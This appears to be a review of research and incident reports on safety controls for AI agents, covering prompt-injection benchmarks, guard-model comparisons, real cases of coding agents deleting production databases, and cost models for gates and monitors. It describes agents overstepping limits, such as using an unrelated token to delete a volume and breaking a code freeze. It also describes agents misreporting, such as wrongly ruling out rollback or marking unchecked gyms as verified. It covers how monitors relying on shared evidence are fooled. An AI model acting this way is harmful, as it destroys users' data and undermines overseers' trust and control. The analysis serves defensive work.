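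If injected text tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, the agent may drop its harmless task. A tool-call gate can block the dangerous call that follows, but this does not correct the agent's goal. AIR had a similar problem when the agent chose a dangerous tool. It let only 2% of hazards through but completed just 4% of tasks safely. In the original design by Xiao and colleagues, AIR ends the task after a repair because the task is already compromised.

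A control can also detect a risk without preventing the harm. When the agent chose a dangerous tool, LlamaFirewall detected a risk in every task, but 62% of the hazards still occurred and the agent finished none of the harmless jobs.

Interventions can also keep coding agents from finishing harmless work. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a set of learned rules in 300 runs of a coding agent. In 55 of them, an intervention left such work unfinished even though the agent could have done it. The main difficulty was getting the agent to continue safely after a rule stopped it.

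### Scores that change with the test

The results for LlamaFirewall and SafeHarness depend heavily on who tested them and how. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their own system on the first 200 of the 2,000 tasks with safety risks in Agent-SafetyBench, added several kinds of attack, and compared it with their reimplementation of LlamaFirewall. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared LlamaFirewall with their own guard model on other benchmarks. The table gives the share of attacks or hazards that succeeded.

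| Test | No guard | LlamaFirewall | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| S³, danger in the request | 100% | 59% | 7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench with added attacks | 49% | 45% | 26% |
| AgentDojo | 17% | 6% | not tested |
| LPS-Bench | 84% | 53% | not tested |

SafeHarness did much better in the S³ study than in its developers' own test, probably because it relies on hand-written rules and the household benchmark repeats a small set of hazards. LlamaFirewall mainly checks whether an agent is doing what its user asked, so it can stop an attacker from diverting the agent but may allow a dangerous action that the user requested.

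The developers of S³ also had a stake in the comparison, since AgentSpec and AIR come from teams that overlap with theirs. The comparison used versions of the controls that an AI agent had rewritten as instructions for the guard agent. These versions disagreed with the originals in at most 6% of cases, so the rewriting probably explains little of the difference between tests. The type of danger, the agent and the choice of rules probably matter more. An operator should be wary of choosing a placement on the basis of one product's good score on one benchmark.

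### Evidence that no agent acted on

In the tests so far, the researchers decided where the danger would enter. Wang and colleagues instead studied unplanned failures. They took 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections and had Claude read each run in full and note where the error began, how it spread, and whether anything in the record contradicted it before the failure.

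Errors usually began early. In the 88 runs for which the study reports a starting point, the median was 18% of the way through, or about step 6 of a 33-step run. The failure typically appeared after a further 67% of the run. In 13 of the 95 runs, the error began when the task was set up, often because a managing agent garbled the user's request when passing it to its team. A check at the start could have compared the team's version with the original.

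In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of these (88%), an agent received the evidence but did not act on it. The agent never mentioned the evidence in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. For example, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

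In 32 runs, this contrary evidence was already in the record when the error began. In another 36, it appeared later, but before the failure, and in the remaining 27, Claude found none. A check when the error began could therefore have found contrary evidence in 34% of the runs, and a check just before the failure could have found it in 72%.

This supports later checks, but it doesn't rule out early ones, because some errors can be found without contrary evidence. In 25 runs, an agent invented a fact, a result or a value, and a rule against storing claims without a source could have stopped many of these immediately. And the long gap before the failure helps a late check only if the agent does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

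Wang and colleagues also had Claude assess which controls could have caught each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, and a clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have caught 67%. Checking beliefs against the real environment could have caught 43%. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the figures are judgments about what might have worked.

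The study has no human check of Claude's annotations, but they have some outside support. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of them. The two need not match, since an error can enter a plan well before the step that makes failure unavoidable.

The 72% figure is harder to interpret because the sample included only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain observations that seem to contradict the agent's beliefs, such as an outdated web page, and the agent may be right to ignore them. A judge that stopped the agent at every apparent contradiction could catch most of these errors but raise too many false alarms to be useful. Estimating the false alarm rate would require the same analysis of successful runs.

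Irreversible harm is almost absent from the sample. The agents mostly answered questions and wrote programs in sandboxes, and none of the 95 runs changed a shared or outside system. A wrong answer wasted only the time spent on it. The study shows a good deal about when agents go wrong, but not whether evidence of an error would have been visible before a payment or deletion.

### Whether more evidence leads to better decisions

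Since the agents ignored so much evidence, a longer record alone may not help a control. Xiong and colleagues tested this by letting guard models read the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a run, or all of it, and measuring how often attacks succeeded on three benchmarks. Their own guard, Vanguard, predicts how the run will continue before judging whether it is safe. The averages for the other guards are calculated from the reported scores.

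| Guard | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 28% | 17% | 12% | 7% |
| TS-Guard | 41% | 27% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35% | 26% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard | 25% | 30% | 29% | 29% |

Vanguard and TS-Guard improved steadily as they received more of the run. Llama Guard 3 improved unevenly, and Qwen3Guard did slightly worse with the whole run than with only the first quarter. Part of Vanguard's advantage may come from its training on about 75,000 partial runs labeled for whether harm would follow.

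A guard that reads only the first quarter of a run probably also has fewer chances to step in. Some of the improvement from seeing more of the run may therefore come from checking more often, and the test doesn't fully separate the two effects.

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent runs without an attacker, found a similar difference when models only had to label finished records. The best model scored 80 out of 100 on complete runs, on a measure that reflects both misses and false alarms. On another set, in which the unsafe runs ended just after the first risky action, the best score was 64, and models tended to call runs safe. Most specialised guard models scored below 40. The shortened records still included the risky action, so a gate that must decide before the action would have had less information.

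More reliable evidence about a single action helped less than one might expect. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent office-style digital tasks with safety rules. In one version, a model predicted the consequences of each action before the agent could take it, much as SafeMCP does. In another, they ran the action in a separate sandbox and used the real result. They also replaced the predictions with irrelevant text or reversed their meaning. These are the scores for an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B (higher is better).

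| Information used in the check | Keeping to the safety rules | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Predicted consequences | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Real result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Real results did no better than predictions. They showed what the next action would do, but the agent still broke rules later in the task. The irrelevant text gave a higher safety score than either, but the agent left more work unfinished. Some of the benefit of checking may therefore come from interrupting the agent, regardless of what information the check provides. The reversed predictions are an extreme case, since the agent completed almost nothing and so had few chances to break a rule.

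These results come from one model, and the predictions had mixed effects on others. They also concern checks on one action at a time. Cordon examines the changes from a whole task together, so its check would still cover a rule violation in a later step. The sandbox result raises concerns about gates that try each command on a copy and then discard the results, but it is less relevant to holding all changes until the end.

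### The comparison that is still missing

Together, the studies by Chen, Xiao and Wang and their colleagues make a strong case against relying on one early check. A request may not show what a command will change, an agent can depart from a harmless plan when it acts, and evidence of an error often appears only after the agent has made it. The studies don't show how common such cases are in everyday work, because the researchers either introduced the dangers themselves or selected runs that had failed. They also don't show that a late check would act on the evidence it receives.

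The most useful next experiment would vary the timing of a check and the amount of evidence separately. The same guard model could check the plan, each tool call, or the finished effects before release, and at each point it would receive either that item alone or the full record so far. This gives six versions to compare on the same tasks, with the same agent and rules.

Each harmful task would need a harmless counterpart that looks the same at the start, so the experiment could measure false alarms as well as misses. The tasks should end in effects that the agent can't undo, such as sending a message to a test server that records its arrival or deleting the only copy of a file. The scoring should count the harm as soon as the action takes effect, even if the harm is repaired later. People who had not built any of the controls should write the tasks and rules.

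If each version ran on separate tasks, such an experiment would need about 430 harmful runs per version to tell a 5% miss rate from a 10% one, nearly ten times the size of Cordon's whole suite. But the result would help an operator decide what to build. If a tool-call gate with the full record caught as much as a check before release, the operator would not need to hold most effects until the end of the task. Holding would be worthwhile mainly for commands whose effects nobody can predict without running them.

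## Whether real damage could be undone

The case for letting agents act and repairing afterwards depends on how often real damage can be undone. Benchmarks give limited evidence about this because their designers decide which repairs are possible. In four reported incidents where a coding agent deleted data that its user wanted to keep, the outcomes ranged from full recovery to no reported recovery.

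### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live one that those companies depended on. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the sequence:

1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch.
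2. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
4. It sent Railway a single request with the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume at once. It held the production database and the backups.

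The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

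### What Railway recovered

Accounts of the outcome conflict, partly because some repeat what Crane wrote that weekend. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". But Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, adds that the recovered data included the more recent data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data back.

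PocketOS appears to have recovered its database, probably in full. These accounts all trace back to the two companies, but Crane had criticised Railway harshly and had little reason to hide any remaining loss.

Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said the data was restored within 30 minutes of Cooper getting involved, but the rental companies went without their recent data for about two days. Crane's first statement already quotes a reply from Cooper on X, so it is unclear why the recovery didn't begin sooner.

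Railway could restore the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the database was hard to recover rather than irreversibly lost, because only Railway could restore the remaining copy. Crane didn't know this when he wrote his statement, and he couldn't have learned it from the request or the dashboard.

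Restoring the database could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental companies. The temporary repair had also created new problems, because recent customers were missing from the three-month-old database while the payment system kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks, though the later recovery presumably shortened it.

### What each control could have detected

The only barrier Crane describes from before the agent started was a set of written rules, some from Cursor and some from PocketOS. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards bans destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the agent could have followed this rule and still deleted the database. The agent's written "confession" isn't proof that it knowingly broke its rules, although Crane treats it as such. A model asked to explain its actions produces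 a plausible explanation, which may not describe what led to them.

A review of the initial plan would probably have found nothing, since the agent decided to delete the volume only after it encountered the mismatch. A tool-call gate would have received `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. It couldn't have determined from these that the volume held production data, but a rule that blocked every volume deletion, or asked a person first, would have been enough.

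Limits on the agent's access could have acted earlier, by keeping the file with the token out of reach or giving the token less authority. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower ones, including tokens restricted to one environment of one project, but concedes that Railway's set-up process made the broadest choice the easiest. A token restricted to staging could not have deleted a production volume, but it would still have allowed deletions within staging, because these restrictions limit where a token works, not what it can do there.

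Railway was in the best position to check the request, because it could look up what the volume contained and which service was using it. Its dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that they could be reversed, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

### Changes at Railway, and their limits

Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API too, and delays the deletion of backups. This staging by the provider works even if the agent's operator has no gate or sandbox. But the volume still goes offline at once, and somebody has to notice in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at six on Friday evening, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to work.

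Railway also recommends that agents connect through an official service with short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools. This doesn't protect a company that leaves a powerful token on disk, because an agent can use the token to bypass the service, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. His suggestions include typing the volume's name, which an agent could do as easily as a person, and approval by text message, which would meet his standard if the agent had no access to the phone.

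The delay covers only some ways of destroying a database. A few weeks after the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), asking for help after a command inside the database had erased a business's bookings, customers and financial records. The customer didn't mention an agent. They cited the PocketOS recovery, but the reply on Railway's forum was that the company could not reverse a database command unless the customer had made backups. The volume was intact, so the safeguards for deleted volumes didn't apply. In another thread, *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), the poster had replaced a volume. The reply distinguished deleting a volume, which allows 48 hours for recovery, from wiping it, which apparently does not.

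The same loss at the same provider can therefore be recoverable or permanent, depending on the command. An operator who had read only about PocketOS would probably have guessed wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

### Replit's mistaken answer about rollback

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders. The agent was made by Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* (danilchenko) counts this among four such deletions in ten months. Lemkin's database was deleted during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

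According to Lemkin's posts on X at the time, he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had access to the live database. A gate could have enforced the freeze with a simple rule that blocked every command that changes data, without judging whether the change was harmful.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin tried it anyway and reported that it worked. The agent was wrong about its own platform, and a user who believed it might have abandoned data that was still available or entered new data over it. How long the restoration took is unclear.

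Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. A mistake during development would then damage only the development database, even if the agent ignored an instruction.

### A live database used as scratch space

The next case comes from one user's account, a July 2026 Reddit post in which a developer said that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself.

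The agent was using Prisma, a toolkit for managing database structure. Its command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds from a folder of past changes. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the production database and started to rebuild it from an outdated folder.

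The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted nearly 130 records of the tools the website covered, along with users, reviews and other content. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated folder didn't include them. The agent soon stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

Backups saved part of the data, and the developer recovered more from other sources. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page records that the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Neither account gives the recovery time. Rebuilding is also weaker than restoring, since a developer can rewrite a software tool's description but can't recreate a visitor's review.

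The developer had not set up isolation, a restricted database account or a confirmation step. A tool-call gate might have missed the danger, because "diff" is normally a harmless comparison. The evidence was in one argument, the address of the shadow database. A simple rule could have blocked the command when that address matched the production address, but someone would have had to know that Prisma empties shadow databases. A read-only database account would have prevented the loss without that knowledge. But it would also have blocked the repairs the agent was there to make, so the better option was to let the agent work on a copy of the database.

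Madden (2026) of Prisma argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such incidents are failures of tools rather than of agents. Prisma's software already blocked an agent's most destructive commands until a person consented, but this works only if the software detects that an agent is running it. The newer Prisma 8 design has no shadow database, which is a more reliable change because it also removes the hazard for people and undetected agents.

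### Forty-eight thousand files behind folder links

The largest reported loss of files also rests on one user's account, a Reddit post from September 2026 that has since been removed. The user, a developer, had asked Claude Code to make a series of repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, test its fixes on the copies and leave the originals alone.

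The first ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes what followed:

1. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one.
2. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. These led to the live project.
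3. The script followed the links and deleted what it found there. Its log counted 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The other 48,218 were live files.
4. After 103 seconds the script finished, and the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

The deletion also damaged the history saved in the `.git` folder, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy on another server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. Other Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows shadow copies, but the accounts report no successful recovery.

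The instruction to leave the originals alone didn't help, because the agent apparently mistook the links for part of the mirror. An agent that misreads the situation can break an instruction while trying to follow it. A guard model that received the script would have had similar trouble, because the danger came from links on the disk that the script didn't list.

A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the mirror should have stopped the script at the first link, because the operating system checks a file's actual location. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, a layer for running Linux programs. The mirror was supposed to protect the originals, but its links let the script reach them. Testing the script on a copy of the mirror would have been safe only if the copy's links no longer led to the live project.

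Ten successful jobs were also weak evidence that the eleventh would be safe. After them, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was still 26%, and only the eleventh job required deleting a large folder.

### Backups that the agent could also delete

At PocketOS and in the September case, the agent had access to the usual backup as well as the original. The same was true at DataTalksClub, which runs online courses. In *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, deepakness quotes a post describing how an agent using Terraform, a tool for managing cloud services, deleted two and a half years of course submissions and the automated snapshots. PocketOS recovered using a copy at another site that its token apparently could not delete.

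PocketOS's recovery supports keeping repair as a last resort, but it is poor evidence for relying on repair, because it depended on a copy that Crane had not arranged or tested and did not know he could use. An operator can rely on a backup only after checking that it is complete, that somebody can restore it, and that the agent's credentials can't delete it.

Written instructions failed in three of the four cases, but for different reasons. Replit's agent acted against a clear instruction. The rule that PocketOS's agent quoted didn't clearly cover the action, and in the September case the agent misunderstood what it was deleting. Training a model to obey more reliably would help mainly with the first problem. Withholding the necessary permission from the agent would have worked in all three cases.

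### Agents misjudge what they can undo

The agents underestimated the danger before acting. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Opus 5 treated a production database as disposable, and Claude Code treated links to live files as part of a disposable copy. A control that relies on the agent to ask before irreversible actions would probably have failed here, because the agent would have seen no reason to ask.

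Two agents overstated the damage they had done. Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback, and the agent at PocketOS called its deletion "irreversible", although Railway later restored the data. Users should therefore check with the service provider before accepting an agent's verdict, and should avoid changing anything that a recovery might need. The Railway customer who lost a database to a command copied its files before restarting anything, and could then try to reconstruct the data from the database's log of changes.

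An agent that tries to repair its own mistake can make the damage worse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to carry on after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. The agents in the July and September 2026 cases did stop and report what they had done, but by then there was little left to protect.

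### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Reported incidents are a selected sample, since few people write about a file they restored in a minute. Four incidents also can't show how often agents cause such damage, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent deleted nothing important. The four could come from thousands of risky sessions or from many millions.

Selection also distorts the apparent share of damage that people manage to repair. Suppose 90% of harmful deletions are repaired, but people publicise only 10% of the repaired cases and 90% of the others. Half of the published cases would then involve permanent loss, although the true share is 10%. The bias can also run the other way when permanent harm is harder to notice. A leaked document may never be noticed, whereas a missing database is obvious within minutes.

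Several news stories about the same incident may add no independent evidence. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the Opus 5 case but traces them to one Reddit user. The articles about the 48,000 files likewise depend on the deleted post, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss. Users can also misidentify the cause. One developer publicly blamed Claude Code for repeatedly discarding unsaved changes, then found that a tool they had built and left running was discarding them.

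All four main cases involve deletion, which may be fully repairable if a copy survives. None involves a payment to the wrong person or a leaked secret, so the cases cover only the kind of damage that is easiest to repair. Two of the four users still reported only a partial recovery or none.

| Incident | Barrier in place | What would probably have stopped it | Recovered | Time to recover | Evidence |
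|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Instruction to change nothing | Blocking all changes to live data during the freeze | Database, by rollback | Unclear | User's posts and the company's response |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Written rules for the agent | A token limited to staging, or a gate on volume deletions | Apparently everything | About two days, including 30 minutes of active recovery | Founder, provider and news outlets |
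| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | None reported | Working on a copy of the database | Most content, some of it rebuilt | Not reported | One Reddit user |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Instruction to leave the originals alone | A sandbox limited to the mirror | Nothing reported | No recovery reported | One Reddit user; post removed |

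## When prevention is worth its cost, and how stages combine

A check adds overhead to every action but prevents harm only on the few that would have caused it. Advocates of early and late controls disagree about whether the harm prevented justifies the overhead. That depends largely on how much of the damage people could repair afterwards, and a simple formula shows how sensitive the answer is to that estimate.

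### The expected cost of one action

Suppose an agent cleans up a company's databases, and the company is considering a gate that checks each deletion. The expected cost of one deletion is

$$p(1-d)(1-u)L + (1-p)fc + k.$$

The values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a deletion is harmful | 0.001 |
| *L* | Loss from a harmful deletion | $100,000 |
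| *d* | Share of harmful deletions the gate stops | 0.8 |
| *u* | Share of the loss that repair later makes good | varies |
| *f* | Share of harmless deletions the gate stops | 0.05 |
| *c* | Cost of each false alarm | $5 |
| *k* | Cost of running the check | $0.01 |

The first term is the harm that gets past both the gate and any later repair. The second is the cost of false alarms, and the third is the cost of the check. Without a gate, the company bears only the harm that nobody repairs.

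If repair is impossible, an unchecked deletion costs the company $100 on average. The gate lets a fifth of that harm through, which costs $20. False alarms add about 25 cents and the check one cent, for a total of $20.26. If repair recovers 99.9% of the loss, an unchecked deletion costs only 10 cents, and the gate raises the cost to 28 cents.

| Share of the loss repaired | Cost without the gate | Cost with the gate |
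|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100.00 | $20.26 |
| 90% | $10.00 | $2.26 |
| 99% | $1.00 | $0.46 |
| 99.9% | $0.10 | $0.28 |

The gate is worthwhile when the harm it prevents costs more than the gate does:

$$p\,d\,(1-u)L > (1-p)fc + k.$$

With these numbers, the two sides are equal when *u* is about 99.7%.

### Overestimating what repair can do

Suppose the company leaves out the gate because it believes repair would recover 99.9% of the loss, but the true figure is 90%. Each deletion then costs $10, instead of $2.26 with the gate. If the company adds the gate and repair would in fact recover 99.9%, the gate adds only 18 cents to the cost of each deletion. A company that is unsure how much repair would recover should therefore lean towards adding the gate.

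Even slight doubt about a backup can change the decision. Suppose the company is 99% sure that its backup would repair 99.9% of the loss, with a 1% chance that the backup is useless. The backup then repairs 98.9% of the loss on average, so an unchecked deletion costs about $1.10 and a checked one costs 48 cents. The gate becomes worthwhile once the chance of a useless backup exceeds about 0.2%. Few companies could justify that much confidence in a backup they have never tried to restore, especially since agents have sometimes deleted the backup along with the original.

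Some loss can also remain after all the data is recovered. PocketOS apparently got its whole database back, but its customers had already spent two days without recent bookings. If a complete restoration still leaves $5,000 of a $100,000 loss, *u* is 95%, and the gate is clearly worthwhile.

The formula assumes that repair works equally well on the harm the gate stops and the harm it misses, but the missed harm may be harder to repair. For example, a filter that misses a paraphrased secret lets the message out, and a person who later reads the log may miss the secret too. The company should therefore estimate *u* from the kinds of harm its gate is likely to miss.

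A company should also include other people's losses in *L*. If it counts only its own, it will spend too little on preventing a mistaken payment or a leak of customers' data.

### What false alarms do to the choice

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's guard model supply real miss and false-alarm rates for the formula. The quick first stage missed 6.6% of the real cases of overstepping and stopped 8.5% of ordinary calls. Both stages together missed 17% and stopped 0.4%. With the other values unchanged, these are the costs per action:

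| Check | No repair possible | 99.9% of the loss repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $0.10 |
| First stage alone | $7.03 | $0.44 |
| Both stages | $17.03 | $0.05 |

Using the first stage alone is better than using the full check when repair would recover less than about 96% of the loss. For actions that people can almost always reverse, the full check is better, and it is accurate enough to be better than no check. The 96% figure is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 cases.

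The cost of a false alarm varies just as much. It may be less than a cent if the agent retries in a safer way, but it could be thousands of dollars if the gate holds back an urgent notification while a company's service is down. At $2,000 per false alarm, the gate in the database example would cost about $120 per action, more than the $100 cost of having no gate and no repair. The company would need a more accurate check for the gate to save money.

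The gate in the database example raises about 62 false alarms for each harmful deletion it stops. If a person has to resolve them, approval fatigue will probably lower *d*.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. In READY, a study cited by Wang and colleagues, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target.

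Automated monitoring also costs money, and can cost about as much as running the agent, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. If the check in the database example cost a dollar instead of a cent, the break-even point would fall from 99.7% to 98.4%, but the gate would still be an easy choice for an irreversible deletion.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

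Adding a second check seems an obvious way to reduce misses. Let *M₁* be the event that the first check misses a harmful action and *M₂* the event that the second misses it. The chance that both miss is

$$\Pr(M_1 \cap M_2) = \Pr(M_1)\Pr(M_2 \mid M_1).$$

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 4% of harmful actions get past both. If the second check misses 70% of what the first one missed, 14% get through. If both miss exactly the same actions, 20% get through and the second check adds nothing.

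Checks that read the same evidence are likely to miss the same actions. In the Slack leak, a second filter that read only the message would lack the same information as the first, even if it used a different model.

In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the guard model allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the model's. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

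Wang and colleagues also cite Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), a study of monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. For example, three monitors that read the same forged invoice cast three votes based on one piece of evidence. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

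A second check can be worth its cost even when it misses much of what the first misses. In the database example, if repair is impossible, reducing the misses from 20% to 14% would save $6 per deletion, and a second check like the first would cost at most about 26 cents. If repair would recover 99.9% of the loss, the same reduction would save less than a cent.

The harness also needs a rule for when the checks disagree. If either check can block an action, the harness misses fewer harmful actions but stops more harmless ones. Two checks that each stop 5% of harmless actions could together stop up to 10%. If both must agree to block, the harness stops fewer harmless actions but misses more harmful ones, as with Claude Code's two stages.

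An operator can measure what a second check would add by planting known harmful actions and testing the second check on the ones the first check misses. The second check could score much better on a general benchmark than on these missed actions.

### Gaps between one control and the next

Two controls can each work correctly and still let harm through between them. Wang and colleagues describe a control by what it assumes, what it guarantees, what it can observe, and what it can block or restore. For one control to rely safely on another, the first control's guarantee *G₁*, together with known facts about the environment *Γ*, must imply the second control's assumption *A₂*:

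$$\Gamma \land G_1 \models A_2.$$

Suppose an agent updates a company's website, which must not name confidential clients:

1. A checker reads version 7 of the site and confirms that it names no confidential clients.
2. The agent rebuilds one page from a fresh customer list, which creates version 8. The page now names a confidential client.
3. The release program assumes that the site has passed its check and publishes version 8.

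The release program needed a guarantee about version 8, but the checker's guarantee covered version 7. The company can prevent this mismatch by having the release program accept only the exact version the checker approved, just as a harness can tie a person's approval to one version of a folder.

A gap can also exist when nothing has changed. For example, a checker might approve an email to the address "project-team" without seeing that the mail server will expand it into a list of people that includes an outside contractor. To close this gap, the harness has to expand the address before the check and make sure the server sends the email only to the people on that list.

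Standing permissions create similar gaps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. By default, once a user approves a shell command, the approval remains valid permanently for that project or command. The user might approve a command pattern that downloads documentation, and the agent might later use a similar command that also writes a file. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if the new command looks suspicious, but only if its monitoring detects the difference.

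In the same framework's example of a payroll agent, an early control sets the limits that a later one enforces. Before each monthly run, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. Because the later check uses the director's own limits, nobody has to copy or reinterpret them. But a cap on the total wouldn't by itself reveal that the agent had swapped two employees' salaries.

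Restoring one part of a system can also create a mismatch, because other parts may still rely on the state it had before the restore. At PocketOS, the payment system kept billing customers who were missing from the restored three-month-old database.

### Correcting an error before it causes harm

The cost formula treats each action separately, but an agent can carry an error from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a run that has three states. A run is clean, contaminated by an error that has not yet caused permanent harm, or irreversibly failed. This table gives the chance of each move at every step:

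| Current state | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − *q* | *q* | 0 |
| Contaminated | *r* | 1 − *r* − *b* | *b* |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, suppose an agent that pays invoices saves the wrong account number with probability *q*, which contaminates the run. At each later step, the agent corrects the number with probability *r* or pays the wrong account with probability *b*. The payment is irreversible, so a run that reaches it has failed permanently.

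Wang and colleagues set the chance of an error at each step (*q*) to 0.03, and the chance that a run with an uncorrected error fails irreversibly at each step (*b*) to 0.05. If the agent never corrects errors, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If the chance of correcting an error at each step (*r*) rises to 0.25, about 60% do. A run with an uncorrected error is then five times as likely to recover as to fail at each step, so only one error in six ends in failure.

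They conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on recovery. But a gate on irreversible actions can also make a large difference by lowering *b*. The next table, calculated from the same model, adds a gate that stops 80% of the harmful payments, which reduces *b* to 0.01.

| Controls | Runs without irreversible failure | Runs that are also free of error at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
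| Neither | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gate | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Recovery | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Gate and recovery | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The gate alone prevents many disasters but doesn't correct errors, so most of the runs that avoid disaster still contain the wrong account number. Recovery alone corrects many errors, but some payments go out before the correction. The two work well together because the gate gives the agent more time to find its mistake.

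Recovery in this model means correcting an error before it does permanent harm, so the result supports checks during a run, such as comparing the saved account number with the invoice. It does not support making the payment first and then trying to get the money back.

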